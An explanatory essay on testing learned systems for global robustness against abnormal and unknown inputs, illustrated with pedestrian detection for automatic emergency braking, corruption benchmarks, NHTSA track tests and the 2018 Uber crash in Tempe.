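# Global robustness: testing learned systems against abnormal and unknown inputs

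## What global robustness means and the terms it rests on

In safety certification, global robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when its inputs are abnormal or unknown. Engineers have long required this of the software they write by hand for aircraft and trains. It is much harder to establish for a learned system, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules that engineers write. Most of the difficulty comes from the inputs. A tester can work through the unusual readings from a thermometer because the range is small, but can't list all the unusual images a camera might produce.

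A pedestrian detector used for automatic emergency braking (AEB) receives images many times a second from a camera behind the windscreen. For each image, it outputs the places where it finds a person, typically as rectangles with confidence scores, or an empty list if it finds nobody. Other software then works out whether the car is about to hit one of those people. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says such systems apply the brakes if the driver has not. Many cars also use radar, but the camera alone is enough to show the problem.

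Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is now common but still imperfect. A 2024 NHTSA rule requires AEB with pedestrian detection on new cars and light trucks from September 2029, and in November 2026 the agency proposed delaying this to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which the systems had trouble at high speed and in low light. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, so titled although the extension was only proposed, reports the agency's administrator as saying that almost all light vehicles already have AEB as standard.

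### Why nobody can list the inputs

A 1920 by 1080 colour image has 2,073,600 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,220,800 values in total. Each value can take 256 levels, so there are 256^6,220,800 possible images, a number with about 15 million digits. A test rig that checked a million images a second for a hundred years would check about 3.2 quadrillion images, a number with 16 digits.

Nearly all of the images in this count are coloured noise that no working camera will ever deliver. The set of images that a real road can produce is far smaller, but it is still far too large to list, and nobody can write a formula that picks out, for example, "images of a street with a person in it". If such a formula existed, engineers would program it and would not need to train a model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers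 from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and other organisations, gives pedestrian detection as its example of an input space too large to specify.

### The basic terms

The *input space* is the set of all inputs the system could receive. For the detector, it is all the images just counted, including noise.

The *intended function* is what the system is meant to do. The detector is meant to find every pedestrian in the vehicle's path. The US rule, whose current text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the car to brake for a pedestrian and also limits unnecessary braking, so a detector that reported people everywhere would fail even though it never missed one. In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying flat on the road. In another, it passes between two parked cars at the same speed. In both, the system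 must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to whatever the driver's own braking produces.

The *training distribution* is the process that generated the images the model learned from, including how often each kind of scene appeared. If the cars that collected the footage drove mostly by day in a dry climate, a person crossing in snow at night is very rare or absent in that distribution.

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A manufacturer might state "paved roads, by day and by night, below 73 km/h". The test conditions in Standard No. 127 show what a more detailed statement looks like, although they are not a manufacturer's ODD. The eCFR text requires pedestrian braking at speeds above 10 and below 73 km/h, on a dry, even surface, at 0 to 40 °C, without rain, fog or smoke, and not while driving towards a low sun. Daylight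 tests need at least 2,000 lux on the road surface, and dark tests at most 0.2 lux. No test takes place at the light levels in between, which include dusk and most lit streets.

People specify an ODD, while the training distribution is a property of the data, so the two can differ. A person in a wheelchair on a dry road at noon is inside almost any ODD one could write for this detector, but outside the training distribution if the training footage contained no wheelchairs.

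An *equivalence class* is a set of inputs that the system is expected to treat alike, so that one test can stand for all of them. For the detector, one candidate is "an adult who crosses from the right in daylight with nothing in the way", which Standard No. 127 tests. How broad to make a class is a matter of judgement. The standard uses its child mannequin in only one scenario, in which the child steps out from behind two parked cars in daylight. Every test in the dark uses the adult mannequin, so using a pass in the dark as evidence about children assumes that the detector treats adults and children alike, which the test does not show. Delseny and colleagues call equivalence classes "extremely difficult to define" when the input is a set of pixels. A tester can see where one range of speed readings ends and the next begins, but cannot tell from an image where the detector stops recognising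 a grey coat as a coat.

A *test oracle* is whatever supplies the correct answer for judging an output. On a test track this is simple, because the crew knows where it put the mannequin, and the run fails if the car touches it. For a million recorded street images, the oracle is usually a group of people who draw rectangles by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Automating this work is circular, because it requires a program that reliably finds pedestrians in images, which is what is being tested. Delseny and colleagues note that such an oracle is hard to build without machine learning. Simulation avoids this problem because whoever places a figure in an artificial scene knows that it is there, but the scene may not resemble a real road.

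### What "robustness" refers to

Delseny and colleagues list the properties that a learned system should have before anyone certifies it, including robustness, which they divide into global and local. Global robustness is the ability "to perform the intended function in the presence of abnormal or unknown inputs". Local robustness is the extent to which the system gives equivalent responses to similar inputs. Their chapter on robustness then divides global robustness in two, so "robustness" covers three separate requirements.

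One demand concerns *abnormal inputs*, which lie outside the normal range but are of a kind that can be specified in advance. The white paper's example is a failed sensor. For the detector, it could be a black frame from the camera or mud on the lens. Standard No. 127 requires the system to watch continuously for malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused solely by a blocked sensor, and to light a warning when it finds one.

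Another demand concerns *unknown inputs*, which come from conditions that nobody specified when the system was built and tested. Real reports make better examples than invented ones, because inventing a condition means specifying it. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article from the trucking press, recounts drivers' reports that AEB on heavy trucks had braked for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. These are complaints about trucks, not measurements on cars, but they show how such conditions are discovered. Whether an input is unknown depends on what the engineers know, not on the image itself. Once someone has reported the overpass shadow, it becomes a known condition, and engineers can test the next version of the system for it.

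The remaining requirement is that similar inputs get equivalent answers. If the detector finds a person in one image, it should also find that person in the same image with a little sensor noise added. This requirement is called *local robustness* when it applies to all small changes to a given image. It doesn't cover mud, snow or wheelchairs unless they change the image very little.

The older aviation software standard DO-178C, as the white paper reports it, defines robustness only by abnormal inputs and conditions, and the white paper adds unknown ones. NASA's guidance on unexpected behaviour in software is closer to the white paper's wording. It describes robustness testing as a check on whether a system can operate correctly or safely, or "degrade gracefully", in exceptional or unforeseen scenarios. The last option matters for the detector because no camera can find a pedestrian at 60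 metres in dense fog. If the system notices this and warns the driver, it has degraded gracefully, but it is not robust by the white paper's wording because it has not performed its intended function. Neither wording is wrong, but an evaluator who does not choose one can reach opposite verdicts on the same car from the same evidence.

The white paper also uses "global robustness" in a second sense, and its glossary doesn't define the term because it only expands abbreviations. In the robustness chapter, this second sense means robustness to several deviations at once, where a deviation is any factor that affects behaviour, including design choices and internal settings of the model. For the detector, the deviations might be weak light, a scratched lens and model weights that engineers rounded to fit the car's processor. Such combinations are worth testing because deviations that are harmless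 alone may cause harm together. In the certification sense, however, "global robustness" means performing the function under abnormal or unknown inputs.

### The certification sense and the formal sense

Researchers who prove properties of neural networks give global robustness its own formal meaning, which is a bound on how much outputs may differ between any two nearby inputs in a stated region. For the detector, the bound could be that if no pixel value changes by more than two levels, the confidence score for a pedestrian changes by at most 0.05, whatever the starting image. Local robustness is the same kind of bound around a single image. Both compare the system's outputs with each other rather than with the correct answer, so neither requires a test oracle.

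A detector can be globally robust in the formal sense but not in the certification sense. Suppose a detector always answers "no pedestrian", with a confidence score of zero, whatever the camera delivers. Its output never changes, so it is locally robust around every image and meets the formal bound with a difference of exactly zero. It fails in the certification sense because it misses every pedestrian. In a car, it would pass both of the false-braking tests in Standard No. 127 but hit the mannequin every time.

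An image of a street with a person in it can be faded into an image of the same street without the person in at most 255 steps, with no pixel value changing by more than one level per step. Suppose a detector must give the same answer to any two images whose pixel values differ by at most one level, and the region where this rule applies includes the blends in between. The detector must then give the same answer at every step, including both ends. Applied everywhere, such a rule allows only detectors that give the same answer to every image. A usable formal definition therefore has to let the outputs for nearby inputs differ by some amount.

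The word "similar" raises a related problem. A distant person may fill a patch 10 pixels wide and 35 tall, about one pixel in 6,000 of the image, and at night a dark coat may differ from the road behind it by only a few brightness levels. Measured by pixel values, the images with and without that person are very similar. Yet the correct answers for them are opposite, so the detector should be sensitive to this small difference. Delseny and colleagues stress that the measure of similarity is the analyst's choice, not a property of the world.

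Stability around each image does not imply good performance over many conditions, and the reverse is also true. The white paper reproduces a well-known 2014 result by Christian Szegedy and others, in which noise too faint for a person to see made a network classify an ordinary photograph as an ostrich. A pedestrian detector with that weakness could still do well in every weather and on every road where anyone drives it, as long as nothing in the world produces that noise.

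Stability is still worth proving, because it can let a single test cover many images. If the detector gives the correct answer on one image, and a proof shows that the answer holds for all small changes to that image, then the neighbourhood is an equivalence class established by proof rather than by a tester's guess. The white paper mentions this possibility. The benefit depends on how many of the images encountered on the road fall within such neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhoods around single images are very small in a space of this size.

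Judging whether the detector is "globally robust" means answering several questions. What is the intended function, and does a warning to the driver count as performing it? In which stated conditions must it hold? Which abnormal inputs can the engineers name, and what does the system do with each? For conditions that nobody named, how did the testers choose their inputs, who or what supplied the right answers, and how much of the range of road conditions did the tests cover? How often may the system still fail after passing? This last question is the easiest to overlook when reading a test result. In May 2026, Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) reported that the car had passed a set of NHTSA tests that includes pedestrian braking. Such a pass shows how the car performed in those runs, and a claim about how it will respond to the next pedestrian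 needs an argument linking it to them.

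## Abnormal inputs that can be specified, and how they are tested

DO-178C, the standard that most airborne software follows, requires normal-range tests, which check that the software works correctly on expected inputs, and robustness tests, which check how it responds to abnormal ones. According to *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report (Cantone, 2020), normal-range tests for numerical inputs use values from the valid equivalence classes and their boundaries, while robustness tests use values from the invalid classes.

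Besides entering invalid numbers, testers running DO-178C's robustness tests start the system in abnormal conditions and feed it the kind of data that a failed source would send. They try to push loops past their limits and force state changes that the requirements forbid. They also check that the software recovers when a calculation overruns its time slot. The requirements have to state the expected response for each case so that testers can compare the result with it.

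### A worked example: airspeed

One example, with illustrative figures, is software that warns pilots in flight when the aircraft is going too fast. Every 100 milliseconds a sensor sends a message with the airspeed in whole knots and a flag that reads "healthy" or "failed". The message format allows any number from −32,768 to 32,767. Speeds from 40 to 450 knots are valid, and the warning must sound above 350. If one or two messages in a row are bad or missing, the software keeps using the last good value. At the third in a row, it must declare the airspeed failed, silence the warning and alert the pilots that it has no airspeed.

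| Class | Test values | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, no warning (40 to 350) | 40, 200, 350 | Warning off |
| Valid, warning (351 to 450) | 351, 400, 450 | Warning on |
| Too low (−32,768 to 39) | −32,768, 0, 39 | Keep the last good value, declare failure at the third bad message |
| Too high (451 to 32,767) | 451, 1,000, 32,767 | Keep the last good value, declare failure at the third bad message |
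| Failed sensor | 200, with the flag at "failed" | Reject the value although the number is valid |
| Timing fault | Gaps of one, two and three messages | Keep the last good value in the first two gaps, declare failure in the longest |
| Bad start | 451 as the first message after power-on | Show no airspeed, because there is no good value to keep |

The tester also has to choose what comes before each bad value. To test 39, the tester first sends 400, so that the warning is on. The warning then stays on if the software correctly rejects 39 and stops if the software wrongly accepts it. Starting from 200 would not reveal the error, since the warning would be off either way.

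The twelve numbers in the first four rows stand for all 65,536 that a message can hold. A tester could send them all in under two hours, but the software's reaction depends on up to three messages in a row. There are about 280 trillion sequences of three, so the tester has to choose which ones to send.

These tests miss one common fault. A blocked sensor may keep reporting 200 knots, on time and with a healthy flag, while the aircraft accelerates. The message looks normal, so the engineers can only catch the error by comparing two sensors. They therefore need another requirement, such as raising an alarm when the two readings differ by more than 20 knots for two seconds. The tester can then hold one reading at 200 knots and raise the other.

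### Why a few values can be enough

One value can safely represent thousands only if the classes cover every input without overlapping. Cantone shows that they do when the rule for grouping inputs is an equivalence relation. This means that every input is related to itself, that if A is related to B then B is related to A, and that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C.

Cantone proposes putting two inputs in the same class if they send the program along the same code path, meaning that the program executes the same instructions in the same order. He concludes that a tester then needs only one value from each class.

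The same instructions can work for one number and fail for another. Suppose the airspeed software also estimates the air pressure on the wings by squaring the airspeed, and stores the square in a space that can hold numbers only up to 32,767. The square of 181 is 32,761, which fits, but the square of 182 is 33,124, which is too large. Every speed from 182 knots upwards therefore gives a wrong pressure, although the software follows the same path as it does for 181. A test at 40 knots alone would pass, while the tests at 200 and 350 would expose the error. Testers use boundary values and a value in the middle because they aren't certain that all the values in a class will behave alike.

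The method also relies on knowing where the boundaries are and what the right response is on each side. It assumes that the software has no memory beyond what the requirements specify. If a reading can affect the result an hour later, a three-message test will not reveal it.

Several of these assumptions fail for a pedestrian detector. Looking alike is not an equivalence relation, as the street scene that fades into an empty one shows, so a tester cannot use it to divide images into separate classes. Cantone gives a numerical example of the same problem, in which two numbers are related if they differ by at most 2. Under this rule, 3 is related to 5 and 5 is related to 7, but 3 is not related to 7.

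Code paths don't help divide images into classes either. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so by Cantone's rule all images form one class, and passing on one image would count as passing on all of them. A finer rule could group images by which of the network's internal units they switch on. But a network with only 1,000 units has up to 2^1,000 on-off patterns, a number with 302 digits, and real detectors have far more units.

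EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for learned components in aircraft. In *Data-Centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-Based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai and colleagues, some of whom worked on the draft, describe the operating domain through the parameters of the data. They sort the data a model may receive in operation into categories that call for different design measures. This is close to the airspeed table, but their example is a flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft can safely fly. An engineer can describe a flight envelope with a handful of numbers, but can't do the same for a camera image.

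### Injecting faults into a camera

Testers can specify many of the ways a camera fails. They can replace the image with a black frame, delete some of its rows, deliver it late or repeat an old one. This is fault injection, which NASA's *Off Nominal Testing* describes as corrupting data or simulating failed resources, such as a lost network connection, while the software runs.

A repeated frame is the camera equivalent of the blocked airspeed sensor. Every pixel is plausible, and the detector may correctly find the people in the image, but they are no longer where the image shows them. Testing the detector on single images can't reveal the problem. The surrounding software has to detect it, for example by checking time stamps or looking for exactly identical frames, which sensor noise would otherwise make very unlikely.

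NASA's guidance also covers methods that require less foresight from engineers. Fuzzing sends randomly generated or altered data to the system. In model-based testing, engineers draw the system's states and the permitted moves between them, and a tool tries every move the drawing leaves out. The software should ignore these moves, so any change in its state is a fault. In tests of a NASA messaging system, a related method based on common fault patterns revealed that a program could receive the same message twice if it asked for messages in quick succession.

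What the tester learns from such a test depends on the requirements. NASA distinguishes a bug, which breaks a written requirement, from a "bad surprise", which is harmful behaviour that no requirement covers. If a detector receives half an image and reports no pedestrians, that is a bug only if the requirements specify what the detector should do with half an image. According to NASA, engineers cannot feasibly list all the causes of bad surprises when they write the requirements.

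US Standard No. 127 already requires cars to detect malfunctions and warn the driver. NHTSA has proposed an amendment that would set procedures for verifying that they do, which it announced in the press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026).

### Corruption benchmarks

Noise, blur, fog and snow come in degrees, unlike a broken camera. The detector should work in light fog, but it will fail when the fog is dense enough. Researchers therefore test it at several levels of severity, using software that adds each effect to ordinary images.

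*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) established the usual design. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It applies 15 corruptions, including snow, frost, fog, heavy compression and several types of noise and blur, each at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. Models must not train on these corruptions, because the aim is to test how well they handle effects that were not in their training data.

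For each of the 15 corruptions, the tester adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The model's "mean corruption error" is the average of these ratios, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but the score still mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored about 77 against AlexNet's 100, but it also made fewer errors on clean images (24% against 43%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much corruption raised the error rate above its clean level. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. It did better on corrupted images because it was better at recognising images in general, not because corruption harmed it less.

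*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection, using datasets that included street scenes from German cities. It scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. To measure how much performance a detector kept, it averaged this score over all corruptions and severities and divided the result by the score on clean images. On the street scenes, a standard detector scored 36.4 on clean images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept about a third of its performance. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the styles of various artworks raised the corrupted score to 17.2 and barely changed the clean score. These results are for 2019 detectors and are weak evidence about current ones.

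Such benchmarks take little work to build because they largely solve the test oracle problem, which is how to determine the correct output for each test input. Adding noise to an image does not move the people in it, so the labels for the clean image still apply. At high severity, those labels may no longer be a fair standard, because snow may hide a person so completely that no human could find them either. Counting the missed person as the detector's error makes sense when testing whether the car is safe in heavy snow, but not when testing whether the detector makes good use of the information in the image.

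The average can also mislead. It gives every corruption equal weight, regardless of how often a car encounters it. A detector that fails in fog but is otherwise excellent can score the same as one that is mediocre in all conditions, although a manufacturer could sell the first with a warning about fog. An evaluator needs the score for each corruption, and preferably the severity at which that score drops below what the function requires.

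That severity is more useful if it has a physical meaning. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random pattern laid over the whole picture, and "severity 3" does not correspond to any visibility on a road. It also ignores distance, although real fog hides a distant person much more than a near one. Sakaridis and colleagues, in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2018), modelled this by mixing each pixel with the colour of the fog according to how far away the object is:

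foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.02, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, a person 10 metres away keeps 82% of their contrast with the background, and a person 60 metres away keeps 30%. A result at that density can support a statement such as "works down to 150 metres of visibility" if the artificial fog resembles real fog. It does not establish whether success on the listed corruptions carries over to unlisted ones.

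### Pedestrian braking on a test track

Testing on a track avoids artificial images, but each run takes time, so testers can try only a few combinations of conditions. Standard No. 127 varies the pedestrian's movement and the light. The adult mannequin crosses the road, stands in the car's lane or walks along it, and the tests in the dark use low and high beams.

Under DO-178C's definitions, almost all of these are normal-range tests. Darkness and a walking adult are ordinary conditions for a braking system, and the braking standard leaves out the weather that would count as abnormal. Even a short list like this is hard to get right. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), an amendment published six months after the rule, corrected an error in the scenario in which parked cars hide the pedestrian.

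Hsu's study in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, a paper for the ESV vehicle safety conference, shows that a few such tests can be a poor guide to the rest. Hsu reports tests, supervised by NHTSA, of eleven 2020 model-year cars from ten manufacturers. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin that crossed from the near side at walking pace, crossed from the far side at a run, stood still facing away, or walked away from the car. The tests took place by day and at night without street lighting, with low beams and with high beams. Hsu recorded whether the car gave a collision warning.

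Hsu's counts add up to warnings in 174 of 190 runs by day, 159 of 191 at night with high beams, and 102 of 152 at night with low beams. Results differed greatly between cars, and the table gives the number of runs with a warning for five of them.

| Car | Day, crossing | Day, not crossing | Low beam, crossing | Low beam, not crossing | High beam, crossing | High beam, not crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
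| 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| 7 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| 9 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian, even in daylight, but usually warned of one standing or walking ahead. Car 5 did the opposite. So "an adult in daylight" is not an equivalence class for either car, and a tester who tried only one movement would have misjudged one of them. The owner's manuals would not have helped, because the manual for car 4 lists running as a difficulty, but the car also missed the pedestrian who crossed at a walk.

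With a pedestrian who was not crossing, car 7 warned in all 11 runs at night with high beams but in only one of five by day. This is a problem for boundary testing, because it suggests that a car which passes in the dark, which an engineer might reasonably take to be the hard end of the range, may still fail by day. The results also give no reason to assume that a car which passes the daylight and dark tests of Standard No. 127 will cope with dusk.

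Hsu used Fisher's exact test to check whether the pedestrian's movement made a difference. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By day, car 7 failed to warn in 4 of 16 runs, and all four failures were among the five runs in which the pedestrian did not cross. There are 1,820 ways to place four failures among 16 runs, and only 5 of them put all four in those five runs. If the failures had fallen at random, the probability of this result would be 5 in 1,820, or about 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation.

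This test measures only consistency, so a car that fails to warn whatever the pedestrian does still counts as consistent. With low beams, Hsu finds that only car 5 behaved inconsistently, but car 8 gave no warning in any of its 11 runs, and car 6 never gave one either. Samples this small also make real differences hard to detect. Car 4 warned in none of 7 low-beam runs with a crossing pedestrian and in 4 of 7 without, yet the difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance. Hsu also describes the high-beam results as similar to those by day, which is true of most of the cars but not of car 8.

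Counting warnings also has limits. A missing warning does not prove that the camera missed the person, because a car that braked without warning would count as a failure. A warning can come too late to help. Hsu reports the moment of warning as a time to collision, which probably means the time left before impact. If so, car 11 with low beams warned of the running pedestrian on average 0.06 seconds before it would have hit them. At 40 km/h, a car travels less than a metre in that time.

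Hsu also examined eight public sets of pedestrian images of the kind used to train detectors. Three included rain, and none was recorded as including snow, fog or smoke. None included information on whether the night images were taken with the car's low or high beams on, although the track tests suggest that this matters a great deal. The manufacturers may have trained on better data, which they do not publish.

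The cars that Hsu describes are now several years old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble at high speed and in low light, which NHTSA cites in support of its proposed delay. The tests come from NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers and includes pedestrian braking from the 2026 model year. NHTSA's release contains no figures, so it does not show how often the cars hit the mannequin or how much they have improved since 2020.

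The proposed two-year delay would also move the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The release's headline uses the word "extends", which may be why some outlets reported the change as final, but the text describes a proposal that is open for comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. According to Land Line, the agency is concerned that manufacturers may otherwise be unable to certify some vehicles, and so be barred from selling them. CollisionWeek reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

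Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, also describes a pending lawsuit in which the manufacturers' trade association argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with existing technology. The manufacturers' main complaint concerns braking for other vehicles at up to 100 km/h. They also warn that the rule would make cars brake erratically. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking, since a manufacturer can make a car pass more pedestrian tests by having it brake on weaker evidence.

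## Why unknown conditions are a different problem

Fault injection, corruption benchmarks and track tests all start from a list of conditions that somebody wrote. For the airspeed software, the list covers every message the sensor can send. Delseny and colleagues argue that no list can do this for pedestrian detection, so evaluators have to test against conditions that nobody has listed. With one unstated step filled in, their argument runs as follows:

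1. An input is abnormal only by comparison with a specification of the normal ones.
2. The input space of a pedestrian detector is too large for anyone to specify.
3. So nobody can define exactly what an abnormal condition is for a pedestrian detector.
4. So evaluators have to assess its robustness against unknown conditions.

The airspeed software shows why the argument starts with a specification. An input of 451 knots is abnormal only because a requirement sets the upper limit at 450.

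The claim about size needs more support, because a huge input space can have a very short specification. A program that sorts two million 32-bit numbers has more possible inputs than the camera has possible images, but its specification fits in one sentence: given any list of two million whole numbers in this range, return the same numbers in ascending order.

Pedestrian detection lacks a rule that connects pixels to people, and Delseny and colleagues explain why in a separate chapter on specifications. The dictionary they consult defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer can write "person" instead, but the dictionary entry for that word leads to "human", which needs its own definition, and so on. None of these definitions comes any closer to pixel values.

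One proposal is to treat the training data as part of the specification, since examples may be the only way to specify some functions. This helps, but examples show what belongs to a class without showing where the class ends. Hsu examined eight image sets, and none was recorded as including snow. An engineer who used one of them as a specification couldn't tell whether a person in snow was outside the detector's task or merely missing from the collection.

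With this reason added, the conclusion follows, as long as it keeps the word "exactly". Engineers can still define many abnormal conditions, such as a black frame or fog of a given density, and should test them, but they can't show that the list is complete.

### What the tester loses

The table for the airspeed software has seven rows, and a reviewer can check that they cover every possible single message. Even if a table for the detector had thousands of rows, nobody would know how many were missing.

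The tester also has no basis for using one test to represent many, because neither code paths nor visual similarity divides images into usable classes. Grouping pedestrians by their clothing relies on a human sense of which people look alike, and the model may have learned to group images differently. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper by Ryan and McDermid, includes a picture in which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus.

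There may also be no correct answer to compare with the system's output. People who label images follow written instructions, which cover the cases their author thought of. If the instructions don't cover a person on a poster, a reflection in a shop window, or a pair of legs visible under a parked van, someone must decide whether each should get a rectangle before the output can be judged right or wrong.

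The tester also can't estimate how often an unlisted condition occurs. Searching recorded footage for rain can show roughly how common it is, but nobody can search for a condition they haven't thought of. Frequency matters because a failure that happens once in a thousand kilometres is far worse than the same failure once in a billion.

### Whether a narrow operating domain solves the problem

A manufacturer could respond by shrinking the operational design domain. If the system operates only on one mapped route, at low speed and in good weather, engineers might hope to study everything that happens there. Delseny and colleagues recommend restricting a model's use when its operating domain isn't fully known.

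Restricting a self-driving car to a domain, such as certain speeds, places and times of day, removes many conditions. It also makes some failures less harmful, since a slower car does less damage. But a domain can exclude only what the car or its operator can recognise. It can limit speed, place and time of day because the car can measure them. It can't exclude pedestrians in confusing clothing, because the car would have to detect such a pedestrian to know that it had left the domain.

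Ryan and McDermid similarly argue that a learned model's written operating limits may be quite different from the limits within which it works. The written limits describe the world in human terms, such as weather and road layout, while the model works on arrays of numbers. They accept written limits for physical components, where engineers design a part for a range of temperatures and a simple sensor shows when it leaves that range. For a learned model, they write that tightening the written limits and adding more tests and data will at best "plug a few more holes."

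They would rather examine the model itself to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is. They present no experiment. Their main example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. It is a useful test of the case for narrow domains because the car was on a route its developers had mapped and driven many times.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with the group's own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System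 and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's system would start only on routes that the company had already mapped. This one was an 11.2-mile (18 km) loop that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. Uber had also limited the speed to 45 mph (72 km/h) and excluded heavy rain and snow. It allowed driving at night, and the road was dry and had street lighting.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

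| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
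| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its previous positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

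The software assigned no particular destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still detect that such a person was crossing, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one, although she was on foot. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car had enough time to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It needed about 42 metres to stop, even under Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up.

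The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision by braking within those limits. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added because the company was worried about false alarms. After that it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

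The crash is good evidence that even a great deal of repetition in a narrow domain doesn't reveal every condition a system will face. It is much weaker evidence that some conditions are impossible to foresee, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day and any of the engineers could have named this one. The rules for tracking and braking contributed to the outcome, as well as learned perception. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

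Whether a condition is unknown depends on who listed the known ones. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, but the results suggest that its system could handle a condition that Uber's had left out.

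Uber also changed its software. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Even if this is right, it concerns a condition that Uber already knew about by then, and is not evidence of how the software would handle the next condition missing from the list.

### How to test for what nobody has named

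A tester can test a system against unknown conditions by choosing a procedure that generates them. The tester can't choose the conditions directly, because a condition stops being unknown once the tester names it.

Suppose an independent team picks 200 streets at random from a city's road register, visits each at a random hour during one year, and records every pedestrian who comes into view. The team doesn't have to think of umbrellas, stilts or carnival costumes beforehand. The sample will tend to include them in proportion to how often they occur on the city's streets, although 200 visits will miss most of the rare ones.

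Every such procedure has limits that somebody chose. Testing on randomly chosen streets in Phoenix will not expose a system to a snowstorm. Delseny and colleagues make the same point about randomly generated disturbances, which come from a domain that a person has defined. Adding random noise to images of empty streets will, in practice, never produce an image of a woman pushing a bicycle.

The engineers also can't reuse a sample of streets once they have studied the failures and retrained the detector on them, because those streets are no longer unknown. They need new streets to support a new claim about unknown conditions.

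Engineers often distinguish between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. If nobody has tried a detector in snow, snow is a known unknown, because the engineers know about the condition but not how the detector will behave in it. They can add a test for it. An unknown unknown is a condition that hasn't occurred to them, so they have to go looking for it. Delseny and colleagues use "unknown/unknown" differently, for inputs outside the distributions of both the training and the test data. By that definition, snow could be an unknown unknown even if everyone on the team had thought of it.

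### The four areas of ISO 21448

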